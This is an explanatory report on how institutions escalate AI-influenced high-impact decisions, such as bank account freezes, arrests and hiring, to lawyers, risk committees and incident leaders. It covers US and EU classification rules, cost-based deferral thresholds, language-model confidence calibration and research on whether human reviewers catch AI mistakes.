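# Escalating High-Impact Decisions Influenced by AI: Legal Review, Risk Committees and Incident Response Leadership

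## What is an escalation pathway, and which AI-influenced decisions need one?

Escalation means passing a decision to a person or body with more authority, expertise or independence than whoever holds it now. Banks, hospitals and police forces did this long before they had AI. This report covers the escalation of AI-influenced decisions, in which an institution acts at least partly on an AI system's output, whether or not a person makes the final choice. Escalation matters most for high-impact decisions, which have legal, financial, physical or similarly serious effects on people or the institution, such as an arrest, a refused loan, a frozen account or the shutdown of a network under attack. An escalation pathway is an arrangement the institution makes beforehand so that staff know who must review such a decision next and what that person may do about it.

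Suppose a bank's model flags a transfer as probable fraud on a Friday evening, and the bank's software freezes the customer's account. She phones on Saturday because her rent has not gone out. Someone now has to decide whether this one account should stay frozen. That decision is a case, and escalating it means asking a senior fraud officer, or perhaps a lawyer, to review the facts about this customer.

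Suppose the officer releases the account and then notices that it is the fifth frozen account that week belonging to someone who has just moved house. Releasing each account helps only that customer, so the officer should now escalate the question of whether the model should stay in use, and on what terms. That question needs to go to someone who can order a retest, change the score at which the model freezes an account, or retire the model.

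Suppose a faulty update goes out overnight, and by morning the model has wrongly frozen thousands of accounts. This is an incident, an event that is causing harm or may cause it. Reviewing the accounts one at a time would take too long, so the bank needs someone with stop authority, the power to switch off the automatic freezes immediately without further approval.

Lawyers, risk committees and incident leaders suit different parts of this. Legal review best suits individual cases, because it mostly applies rules to one set of facts. A risk committee meets on a schedule, reads figures drawn from many cases and decides whether a system stays in use. An incident commander is the one person who directs the response to an incident, whatever their usual rank, and has that authority only for hours or days. The three roles overlap a good deal. The lawyer also advises whether the bank may lawfully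 use the model at all and, during the incident, whether it must tell its regulator. The committee will want to know afterwards why nobody tested the update.

Problems are easy to miscategorize because nearly all of them first appear as individual cases. A fraud officer can release every wrongly frozen account assigned to her, correctly and on time, without learning that her colleagues are releasing hundreds more. So the bank also needs someone to count all the releases, and a threshold at which it stops treating them as separate cases.

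### The parts of a pathway

Whatever the bank escalates, it has to settle seven things in advance. It needs a trigger, which is a stated condition that requires escalation, such as any freeze that blocks a rent payment. It needs a sender, whose job is to notice when that condition is met, and a receiving body that knows it is now responsible for the matter. The receiving body needs a decision right, the recognised authority to approve, refuse or change something, because without one it can only offer an opinion. The bank also needs a deadline, which might be four hours for the rent payment and a month for a retest of the model. It needs a record of the model's output, what the reviewer saw, what she decided and why. Finally, it needs a fallback in case nobody answers.

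The fallback, which applies when nobody responds in time, is easy to forget but can decide the outcome. If the senior officer is away and the four hours run out, the freeze either stands or lapses. If it stands, the model has in effect made the final decision, even though the bank's policy assigns that decision to a person. If it lapses, a thief may empty the account. A bank could sensibly let the freeze lapse on a small payment and keep it on a transfer of somebody's life savings, but it has to choose these defaults in advance.

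Many large firms, especially banks, divide these roles according to the three lines model. The first line, here the fraud team, runs the activity and owns its risks. The second line, usually risk management and compliance, sets limits for the first and challenges its choices. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two. Audit should stay out of individual decisions because it would otherwise have to audit its own work later. The EU's code of practice now requires a similar division at companies that build general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities they must allocate as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The last three closely resemble the three lines, and oversight belongs above them, roughly at board level.

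### Two official tests of high impact

Few institutions could do all this for every use of AI. The US government and the European Union have each specified in writing which uses deserve extra control, but they took quite different approaches.

The American test covers federal agencies. Russell Vought (2025) set it out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in certain areas, including civil rights and privacy; access to credit, housing or employment; health and safety; and critical infrastructure. M-25-21 merged the Biden administration's separate categories for "rights-impacting"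 and "safety-impacting" AI, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

Vought also listed fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, enforcing sanctions, deciding on federal loans and screening job applicants. The presumption covers how serious the effect is, but it applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, so agencies still have to judge how much the output counted. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a listed area and still fall outside the definition of high-impact. An official who reaches that conclusion must submit it in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it at any time.

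This gap already matters in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, took the view in August 2026 that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the stricter category. Yet pre-employment screening and hiring are both on Vought's list. Both positions can be right only if hiring staff give the AI's output less than principal weight, and nobody can tell from a memo whether they do.

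Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency must escalate the system before deploying it. The agency tests the system and writes an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign. If the use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop it. Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice, and the officer cannot delegate that power. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

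On paper, that is a pathway with a named person at the end, but practice looks less consistent. The inspector general for the IRS, the US tax authority, examined five deployed high-impact AI uses and found no documented impact assessment for two of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline for adopting the minimum practices.

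The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has meanwhile loosened its own rules. Its revised AI directive, in effect since September 2026, still bans relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of benefits. But the Chief AI Officer may now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that these waivers require no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The objection is fair, given that Vought's terms for waivers are stricter. Those terms presumably apply wherever the two policies overlap, because a DHS waiver must still comply with government-wide policy.

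M-25-21 was still the working standard in autumn 2026. The revised DHS directive uses its definition, and the inspector general assessed the IRS against it. A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), adds contract requirements for large language models.

The European test is a list. Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products (or is such a product itself), or if its intended purpose matches a use case in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas:

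- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The use cases within each area form a closed list, which the Commission can change only through a formal legal act. The list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

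According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a provider can still exempt a listed system if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already done, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider cannot exempt a system that profiles people.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that, among other changes, delayed the duties for Annex III systems until December 2027. The core requirements are unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Annex III still covers the same areas, from recruitment and credit to law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (late November 2026).

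In the United States, the agency using an AI system judges whether it is high-impact by how much weight its output carries in a decision, while in Europe the provider classifies the system by what it is for, under the supervision of national authorities. The same software could therefore be high-impact in one American office and not in the next, whereas its European class is supposed to be fixed before it is used. In both places, whoever makes the first judgement has a reason to prefer that the system fall outside the category. Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from either category, though in Europe the human's role can help to show that the AI's task is merely procedural or preparatory.

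Neither test covers the frozen bank account, even though the freeze left the customer's rent unpaid. M-25-21 does not govern private banks. The private services listed in Annex III are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not freezing accounts on suspicion of fraud. An institution that builds pathways only where an official list requires them will miss decisions like this, so it needs its own definition, which should start from how a decision affects people.

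### A summary on the investigator's desk

Both tests are harder to apply to AI summaries. Suppose a federal investigator uses an AI tool to summarise forty witness statements, reads the summary and decides to seek a search warrant.

Under M-25-21, the answer depends on what else she read. If she read the statements herself, the summary was a convenience. If she did not, everything she knows about them came through the AI, and it is hard to see what else the principal basis could be. Vought wrote "a principal basis", so there can be more than one. The classification can therefore change with her workload. The list of presumed uses includes AI translation when it directly informs an agency decision. A summary involves more selection than a translation, so it seems at least as strong a candidate. Under the revised DHS directive, translation and transcription do not amount to relying on AI as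 the "sole basis" for an action. This does not conflict with treating a summary as a principal basis, because "sole basis" is a much harder condition to meet, and an output can easily be a principal basis without being the only one.

The law-enforcement entries in Annex III of the EU AI Act include evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation, but not plain summarising. A tool that also points out which witnesses contradict themselves comes close to evaluating evidence, and its provider would probably claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. That claim looks weak because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, the exemptions should be read narrowly. The European Commission would also deny them to a preparatory function linked to a high-risk system if its outputs materially influence the examination of an individual case. If the investigator uses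 a general chatbot instead, its provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude police work while marketing the chatbot for such uses.

A sensible rule is to treat the summary as high-impact whenever the person deciding has not read the material it summarises. Keeping a record of the summary then becomes important, but US rules leave a gap. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an AI output may become a federal record if the agency relies on it to make a decision. But some of these records count as "intermediary", and the agency may destroy them once the next document exists. If the agency destroys the summary, a later reviewer will have the investigator's report but no way to tell whether a mistake in it came from her or the AI.

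### Who usually holds which role

The table lists typical roles for escalating a case, though titles and powers vary between institutions and countries. In cybersecurity, software may make the first decision, because some protective actions cannot wait for a person. Vought's memorandum allows for this, but agencies must still work out who oversees the automated action and who is accountable for it.

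| Decision | Decides first | Reviews | Can stop the action | Outside body that may be involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative | Investigator | Supervising officer, legal adviser | Supervising officer | Prosecutor, court |
| Financial | Fraud analyst or loan officer | Senior fraud or credit officer | Head of fraud or credit operations | Financial regulator, ombudsman |
| Compliance | Alert analyst | Compliance officer, legal adviser | Head of compliance | Financial intelligence unit, sanctions authority |
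| Cybersecurity | Security analyst or automated control | Security manager, legal adviser | Incident commander | National cybersecurity agency, police, data protection authority |

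## What should trigger escalation, and where should the threshold lie?

Senior officers and committees can act only on what reaches them, so an escalation pathway depends on its triggers. Most triggers respond to one of seven things: how much harm a decision could do, whether anyone could undo it, how uncertain the model's output is, how unusual the case is, whether a person disagrees with the output, whether results are shifting over many cases, and whether a staff member is worried. Each misses some cases, so an institution will usually need several.

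### What each kind of trigger misses

Size of harm is the natural place to start. Canadian federal departments measure it with the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire they must complete when they begin designing an automated decision system and again before it goes into use. Its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and the score puts the system in one of four impact levels. The level determines, among other things, how much people must be involved in the decisions. Departments that do not know the answer to a question must select the lowest score, which looks like a mistake because a department that knows little about its own system may end up with less oversight of it.

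A harm trigger also misses small harms that add up to a large one. If a bank escalates only payment freezes above $10,000, its model could wrongly freeze thousands of $300 payments without anyone senior reviewing any of them.

Using irreversibility as a trigger means escalating some decisions that look minor. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval before an AI agent (software that plans and carries out tasks itself) does something irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. However, reversing a decision doesn't always undo its effects. A bank can unfreeze a customer's account in seconds, but she may already have lost her flat because of the freeze.

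An uncertainty trigger escalates a case when the model's confidence is low, so it misses confident mistakes. A novelty trigger can catch some of these because it depends on how unusual the case is, not on the model's confidence. IMDA's examples are a delivery route twice as long as the median and an agent that opens a database outside its job. But a novelty trigger will miss a fraudster who copies ordinary payments, and it will flag many honest people. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, trains recruiters to watch for agents that misread non-standard career paths. Sending every applicant with such a career path to a human reviewer protects them from the model's mistakes, but it probably makes them wait longer.

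Disagreement between a person and the model is a good reason for a second look, provided the person formed an independent view. But this trigger misses every case where both reach the same wrong answer. IMDA suggests tracking how often staff reject or change what an agent does, because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A low rate could equally mean that the agent is good, and an institution would have to recheck a sample of cases to find out. Institutions can also discourage disagreement by accident if they make analysts justify overruling the model but not agreeing with it, since agreeing is then less work. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written justification either way.

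All of these apply to one case at a time, whereas drift is a change across many cases, in the data a model receives or in how well it performs. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations control machine-learning systems in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*. They point out that a model can get worse while processor and memory readings stay normal, so engineers run statistical comparisons between new data and old. These tests show that something has changed but often not why, and poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue. The tests also miss a model that has been wrong since launch, because nothing has changed. And if fraudsters change tactics without changing how their payments look, the bank will find out only from its losses.

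The remaining trigger is a staff member's concern that something is wrong. It is the only trigger that works for problems nobody foresaw, because someone has to define the others in advance. It fails when staff are too busy, too new or too worried about their jobs to speak up, and the institution doesn't know how many concerns go unreported. Staff should therefore be able to escalate a concern without proof or their manager's permission.

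### Chow's rule and learning to defer

For the uncertainty trigger, researchers have worked out where the threshold should lie. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a correct decision costs nothing, and passing the case to someone else costs *c*. If the model's best guess has probability *q* of being right, acting on it costs 1 − *q* on average. Passing the case on makes sense when that is at least *c*, which gives the rule:

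*pass the case on if q ≤ 1 − c*

This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general version in which *c* can vary from case to case. For a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2, the rule means escalating any case with a probability between 20% and 80%. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the exact probability does not matter outside that band, since 88% and 96% lead to the same action. A bank therefore needs accurate probabilities mainly near its two thresholds.

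Researchers still use the rule, for example to decide when an AI agent that turns clinical questions into database queries should withhold its answer (*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, 2026).

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as a fixed price. Learning to defer, a line of research that grew out of it, also models her mistakes. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, derive the basic rule for a setting where all mistakes cost the same and review is free:

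*defer if P(reviewer is right | x) > P(model's best guess is right | x)*

Here *x* is all the information the system has about the case. The reviewer can beat even the best possible model because she may know something that is not in *x*, such as what the customer said on the phone.

The two rules can give different results. If the model's confidence is 70% and the reviewer gets only 60% of such cases right, Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2 sends her the case, but learning to defer does not. If the model's confidence is 95% and she gets 99% of such cases right, only learning to defer sends her the case.

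*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a penalty, *c*, for consulting the reviewer, so the system defers only if the model's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by more than *c*. If the reviewer had the same error rate, *e*, on every kind of case, this would be Chow's rule with *c* + *e* in place of *c*. Learning to defer therefore improves on Chow's rule only if the reviewer's accuracy varies and the system can predict how. With several reviewers, the system has to estimate how each one's accuracy varies, as in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026).

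A reviewer's accuracy can vary even within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method uses a reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers to help decide whether to send them the next case. It beat standard learning to defer on three tasks, though with simulated reviewers.

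Handing the whole case to a reviewer can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example where combining the reviewer's information with the model's is more accurate than letting either decide alone. A bank could instead have an analyst find out one fact, such as whether the customer has just moved house, and add it to the model's data.

### A worked example with illustrative figures

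The figures here are invented to show the method. Suppose a wrong freeze costs $500, a missed fraud $4,000 and a review $40, and reviewers decide wrongly 10% of the time, whether or not the customer is honest. For a payment with fraud probability *p*, the expected costs in dollars are:

- freeze without review: 500(1 − *p*)
- clear without review: 4,000*p*
- review: 40 + 0.1 × [500(1 − *p*) + 4,000*p*] = 90 + 350*p*

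| Fraud probability | Freeze | Clear | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $495 | $40 | $94 | Clear |
| 5% | $475 | $200 | $108 | Review |
| 11.1% (1/9) | $444 | $444 | $129 | Review |
| 30% | $350 | $1,200 | $195 | Review |
| 50% | $250 | $2,000 | $265 | Freeze |

Review costs less than clearing when *p* is above about 2.5%, where 4,000*p* equals 90 + 350*p*, and less than freezing when *p* is below about 48%, where 500(1 − *p*) equals 90 + 350*p*. Its saving over the cheaper of the two peaks at about $316 when *p* is 1/9, where clearing and freezing cost the same.

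The 50% case falls outside the band, even though the model's prediction is about as uncertain as it can be. A missed fraud costs eight times as much as a wrong freeze, so the difficult choices are at low probabilities of fraud. A bank that defined "uncertain" as 40% to 60% would spend its reviewers' time on cases where review saves little or loses money.

The band also depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. If they erred 20% of the time, the band would shrink to about 4–30%. Review would never be worth paying for if their error rate exceeded about 45%.

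Suppose the reviewer always follows the model, freezing payments it scores above 1/9 and clearing those below. Every case ends as it would have without her, so review adds only its $40 cost. The bank could still truthfully report that a person looked at every doubtful payment. How close real reviewers come to this has to be tested by experiment.

### Ranking cases when reviewers are scarce

Suppose the bank scores 10,000 payments a day and 12% fall in the band, which makes 1,200 reviews. At 15 minutes each, they take 300 hours a day and need about 43 reviewers working seven hours each. If the reviewers always followed the model, the bank would spend $48,000 a day on reviews that changed no decisions.

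If the bank has only 20 reviewers, they can handle 560 payments. Sorting the queue by fraud score would be a poor way to choose them. It would put a payment scored at 47%, where review saves about $10, far ahead of one scored at 11%, where it saves more than $300. The bank should sort by the gain from review, which is the cost of the cheaper unreviewed action minus the cost of review:

- for *p* below 1/9: 3,650*p* − 90
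- for *p* above 1/9: 410 − 850*p*

Reviewers then work down the list until they run out of time. If the last case they reach has a gain of $150, the band in effect narrows to between 6.6% and 31%. When some reviews take longer than others, the bank should rank cases by gain per minute of review.

The remaining payments need a default, which on these figures is to clear those below 1/9 and freeze those above. IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when its human supervisors can't be reached. For a bank that advice is ambiguous, because denying a payment stops the money while denying a freeze lets it go.

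Scarcity also changes who should review what. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), an analyst who is better than her colleagues at everything should take only the hardest cases. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024) built a system that predicts the probability of human error and assigns fraud cases to minimise the total cost of mistakes within each analyst's workload limit. It cut that cost by 8.4% on average. But the analysts were synthetic, as were the 50 in *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023), a public dataset for testing such methods, so the savings at a real bank are unknown.

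### Are the probabilities honest?

The calculation assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the payments it scores at 10% turns out to be fraud. If a payment scored at 2% actually carries a 6% risk, the bank clears it at an expected cost of $240 when a review would have cost $111. Nobody has exact probabilities in practice, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), and Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly off. One remedy is to set separate thresholds for each class, which *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) traces to earlier work.

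A bank can only partly check its fraud model against actual outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes that a bank never learns whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent. Investigating a random sample of freezes would supply some of the missing outcomes.

Language models raise a further problem, because the easiest way to get a probability from one is to ask how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with 15 models and 200 private multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105.

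Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest guesser. The worst, with a Brier score of 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models. The Brier score partly rewards correct answers, the test is small, and its questions don't resemble fraud alerts. But the scores vary enough that an institution has to test the particular model it uses.

Stated confidence looks less reliable in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. The problem may lie in how models report confidence, since *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated.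 *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by intervening on them. A bank that rents a commercial model usually cannot do the same because it has no access to the model's internals.

Writing the threshold into the prompt does not solve this either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the models abstain slightly less. In an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues, larger models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90%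 they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to recalibrated confidence. This clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 50%, but did worse than that line at 75% when it was calibrated on one set of questions and used on another. The threshold therefore belongs in the bank's own software, and the bank has to calibrate it on its own cases and recalibrate when those cases change.

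### Shared mistakes and missing prices

The 10% error rate also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's. Reviewers often look at the same data as the model, so they may miss the same frauds. For a payment scored at 5%, review costs $107.50 and clearing costs $200. Suppose reviewers miss 60% of the frauds that the model scores this low, while still wrongly freezing 10% of honest customers. Review would then cost $207.50, so the bank would do better to clear the payment.

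Nalisnick and colleagues found a related problem in a method that merges the two judgements. As the model approaches the best possible predictor, the independence assumption fails and the merged prediction becomes less well calibrated. They also proved that a deferral system needs fairly detailed information about where the reviewer outperforms the model. It cannot have this if her advantage comes from information that nobody enters into the system. The system may therefore fail to send her the cases where she would help most, which is a good reason to send her some cases at random.

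The $500 for a wrong freeze is probably the hardest figure to defend. If the payment is a house deposit, a missed fraud would cost $40,000, and everything else stays the same, the review band moves to between about 0.25% and 9.2%. Above 9.2% the bank freezes the deposit without human review, although about nine in ten customers at that score are honest. This happens because the calculation still counts a wrong freeze as a $500 loss, when the buyer might lose the house. The bank would bear little of that loss, so it has no strong reason to correct the figure.

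### Triggers that do not depend on cost

A bank can raise the $500, but some triggers, such as the rule that a person must always review the evidence before an arrest, do not follow from any cost figure. If a wrongful arrest costs $1 million, a review still costs $40 and the reviewer never errs, then review is worth its cost only when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 25,000. With any finite cost for a wrongful arrest, there is some level of confidence at which the police should skip the review. With an infinite cost and a fallible reviewer, the police could never justify arresting anyone.

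Someone defending the rule only by weighing harms against savings can reply that nobody can calibrate a model to 1 in 25,000, so the police should always review to be safe. That argument is reasonable for today's systems, but it would weaken as they improved, while the rights-based argument would not. Rights exist to forbid trading the harm to one wrongly arrested person for small savings on everyone else. The police also owe the person they arrest a decision by someone who weighed the evidence and can explain it, even if the arrest turns out to be correct.

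UK data protection law has a threshold of this kind. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The definition does not depend on the model's confidence or the cost of a review. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and a reviewer who always follows the model seems unlikely to count as meaningful involvement. Rights-based oversight can still vary in strength. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts that lighter methods may be enough elsewhere.

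Mandatory reviews use the same reviewers as optional ones, so an institution has to set aside hours for them before ranking other cases by the gain from review. Suppose the bank with 20 reviewers decides that a person must look at every freeze that blocks a rent payment, and there are 100 a day. Those reviews take 25 of its 140 daily reviewer hours and leave time for 460 other cases. Some of the 100 will have fraud scores above 48%, where review costs more than it saves, but the bank will still review them.

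## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The fraud example assumed that reviewers decide wrongly 10% of the time, whatever the model's score. Real reviewers usually see the AI's output before they decide, and it can influence their decision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that use security-scanning software, it produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Most of the experiments below measure errors of commission, because researchers can easily give people wrong advice and count who follows it. Omission may be the bigger problem for an escalation pathway, since a fraudulent payment that the model scores as safe may never reach a reviewer.

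### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The test was harsh, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

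Doctors resisted a language model's mistakes better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system that cites medical sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's answers led them to correct 110 mistakes and to abandon 23 correct answers.

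In 48 decisions, the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one citation supported it. The groups are small, and nobody randomised the citations, so a physician who was already half persuaded may have been more inclined to see support in them. Still, the result suggests that sources, which institutions often ask for as a safeguard, can make a wrong answer harder to resist.

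In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They gave up a correct first judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong first judgment in 29. The 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' seemingly worse results, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI gave no wrong advice to follow.

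The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. A bank should likewise expect its analysts to correct fewer mistaken freezes if they can confirm a freeze with one click but must fill in a form to lift it.

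### Overruling the AI without catching its mistakes

Reviewers who often overrule the AI do not necessarily catch its errors. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this with professionals. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times each. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

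The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, but didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They slightly favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI. Although they ignored much of its advice, they didn't selectively reject the discriminatory part.

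The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. They also paid participants according to how well the chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI, so the study partly tested what people do when fairness costs them money. That doesn't make it less realistic, since participants said in interviews afterwards that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

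### When a reviewer adds something

A reviewer could make some mistakes of this kind and still be worth having. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

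Who was better to begin with made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding them made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and pool of participants on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
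| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, reviewers become less useful as models improve, unless they have information the model lacks. These experiments predate today's language models, which makes the concern more pressing. A bank might still accept slightly worse results overall if its analysts reliably stopped the few mistakes that would ruin a customer, but it would need evidence that they do.

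### Green's argument that oversight rules can do harm

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the research of the time. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the individual decisions.
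2. This condition protects people only if the overseers can do what the policy expects of them.
3. The vast majority of research suggests that they can't do it reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, and lets vendors and agencies push responsibility onto front-line staff.

Green wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. He did not want to remove the reviewers or ban the algorithms.

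Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers show automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Among experts doing tasks from their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task.

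This weakens the third step of Green's argument but doesn't refute it. The radiologists, dermatologists and recruiters were all doing something close to their jobs. When wrong advice contradicted a dermatologist's correct answer, the dermatologist kept that answer about two times in three, which is useful but hardly reliable. Green's argument requires only that reviewers don't catch mistakes reliably, and the newer studies mostly support that. They don't support the claim that reviewers offer no protection.

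His fourth step is a claim about what governments would do without the rule, and none of these experiments tests it. An agency with no duty to provide a reviewer might buy the same software and save the reviewer's salary. The argument is also weaker where human review is one of several requirements. M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal AI, requires testing, an impact assessment and an independent review before deployment, so an agency can't satisfy it just by adding a person at the end. These requirements only help if agencies follow them, and the IRS had no documented assessment for two of the five uses its inspector general examined.

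The rights-based case for human review before an arrest doesn't depend on accuracy, but it does require a reviewer who does more than confirm whatever the AI suggests.

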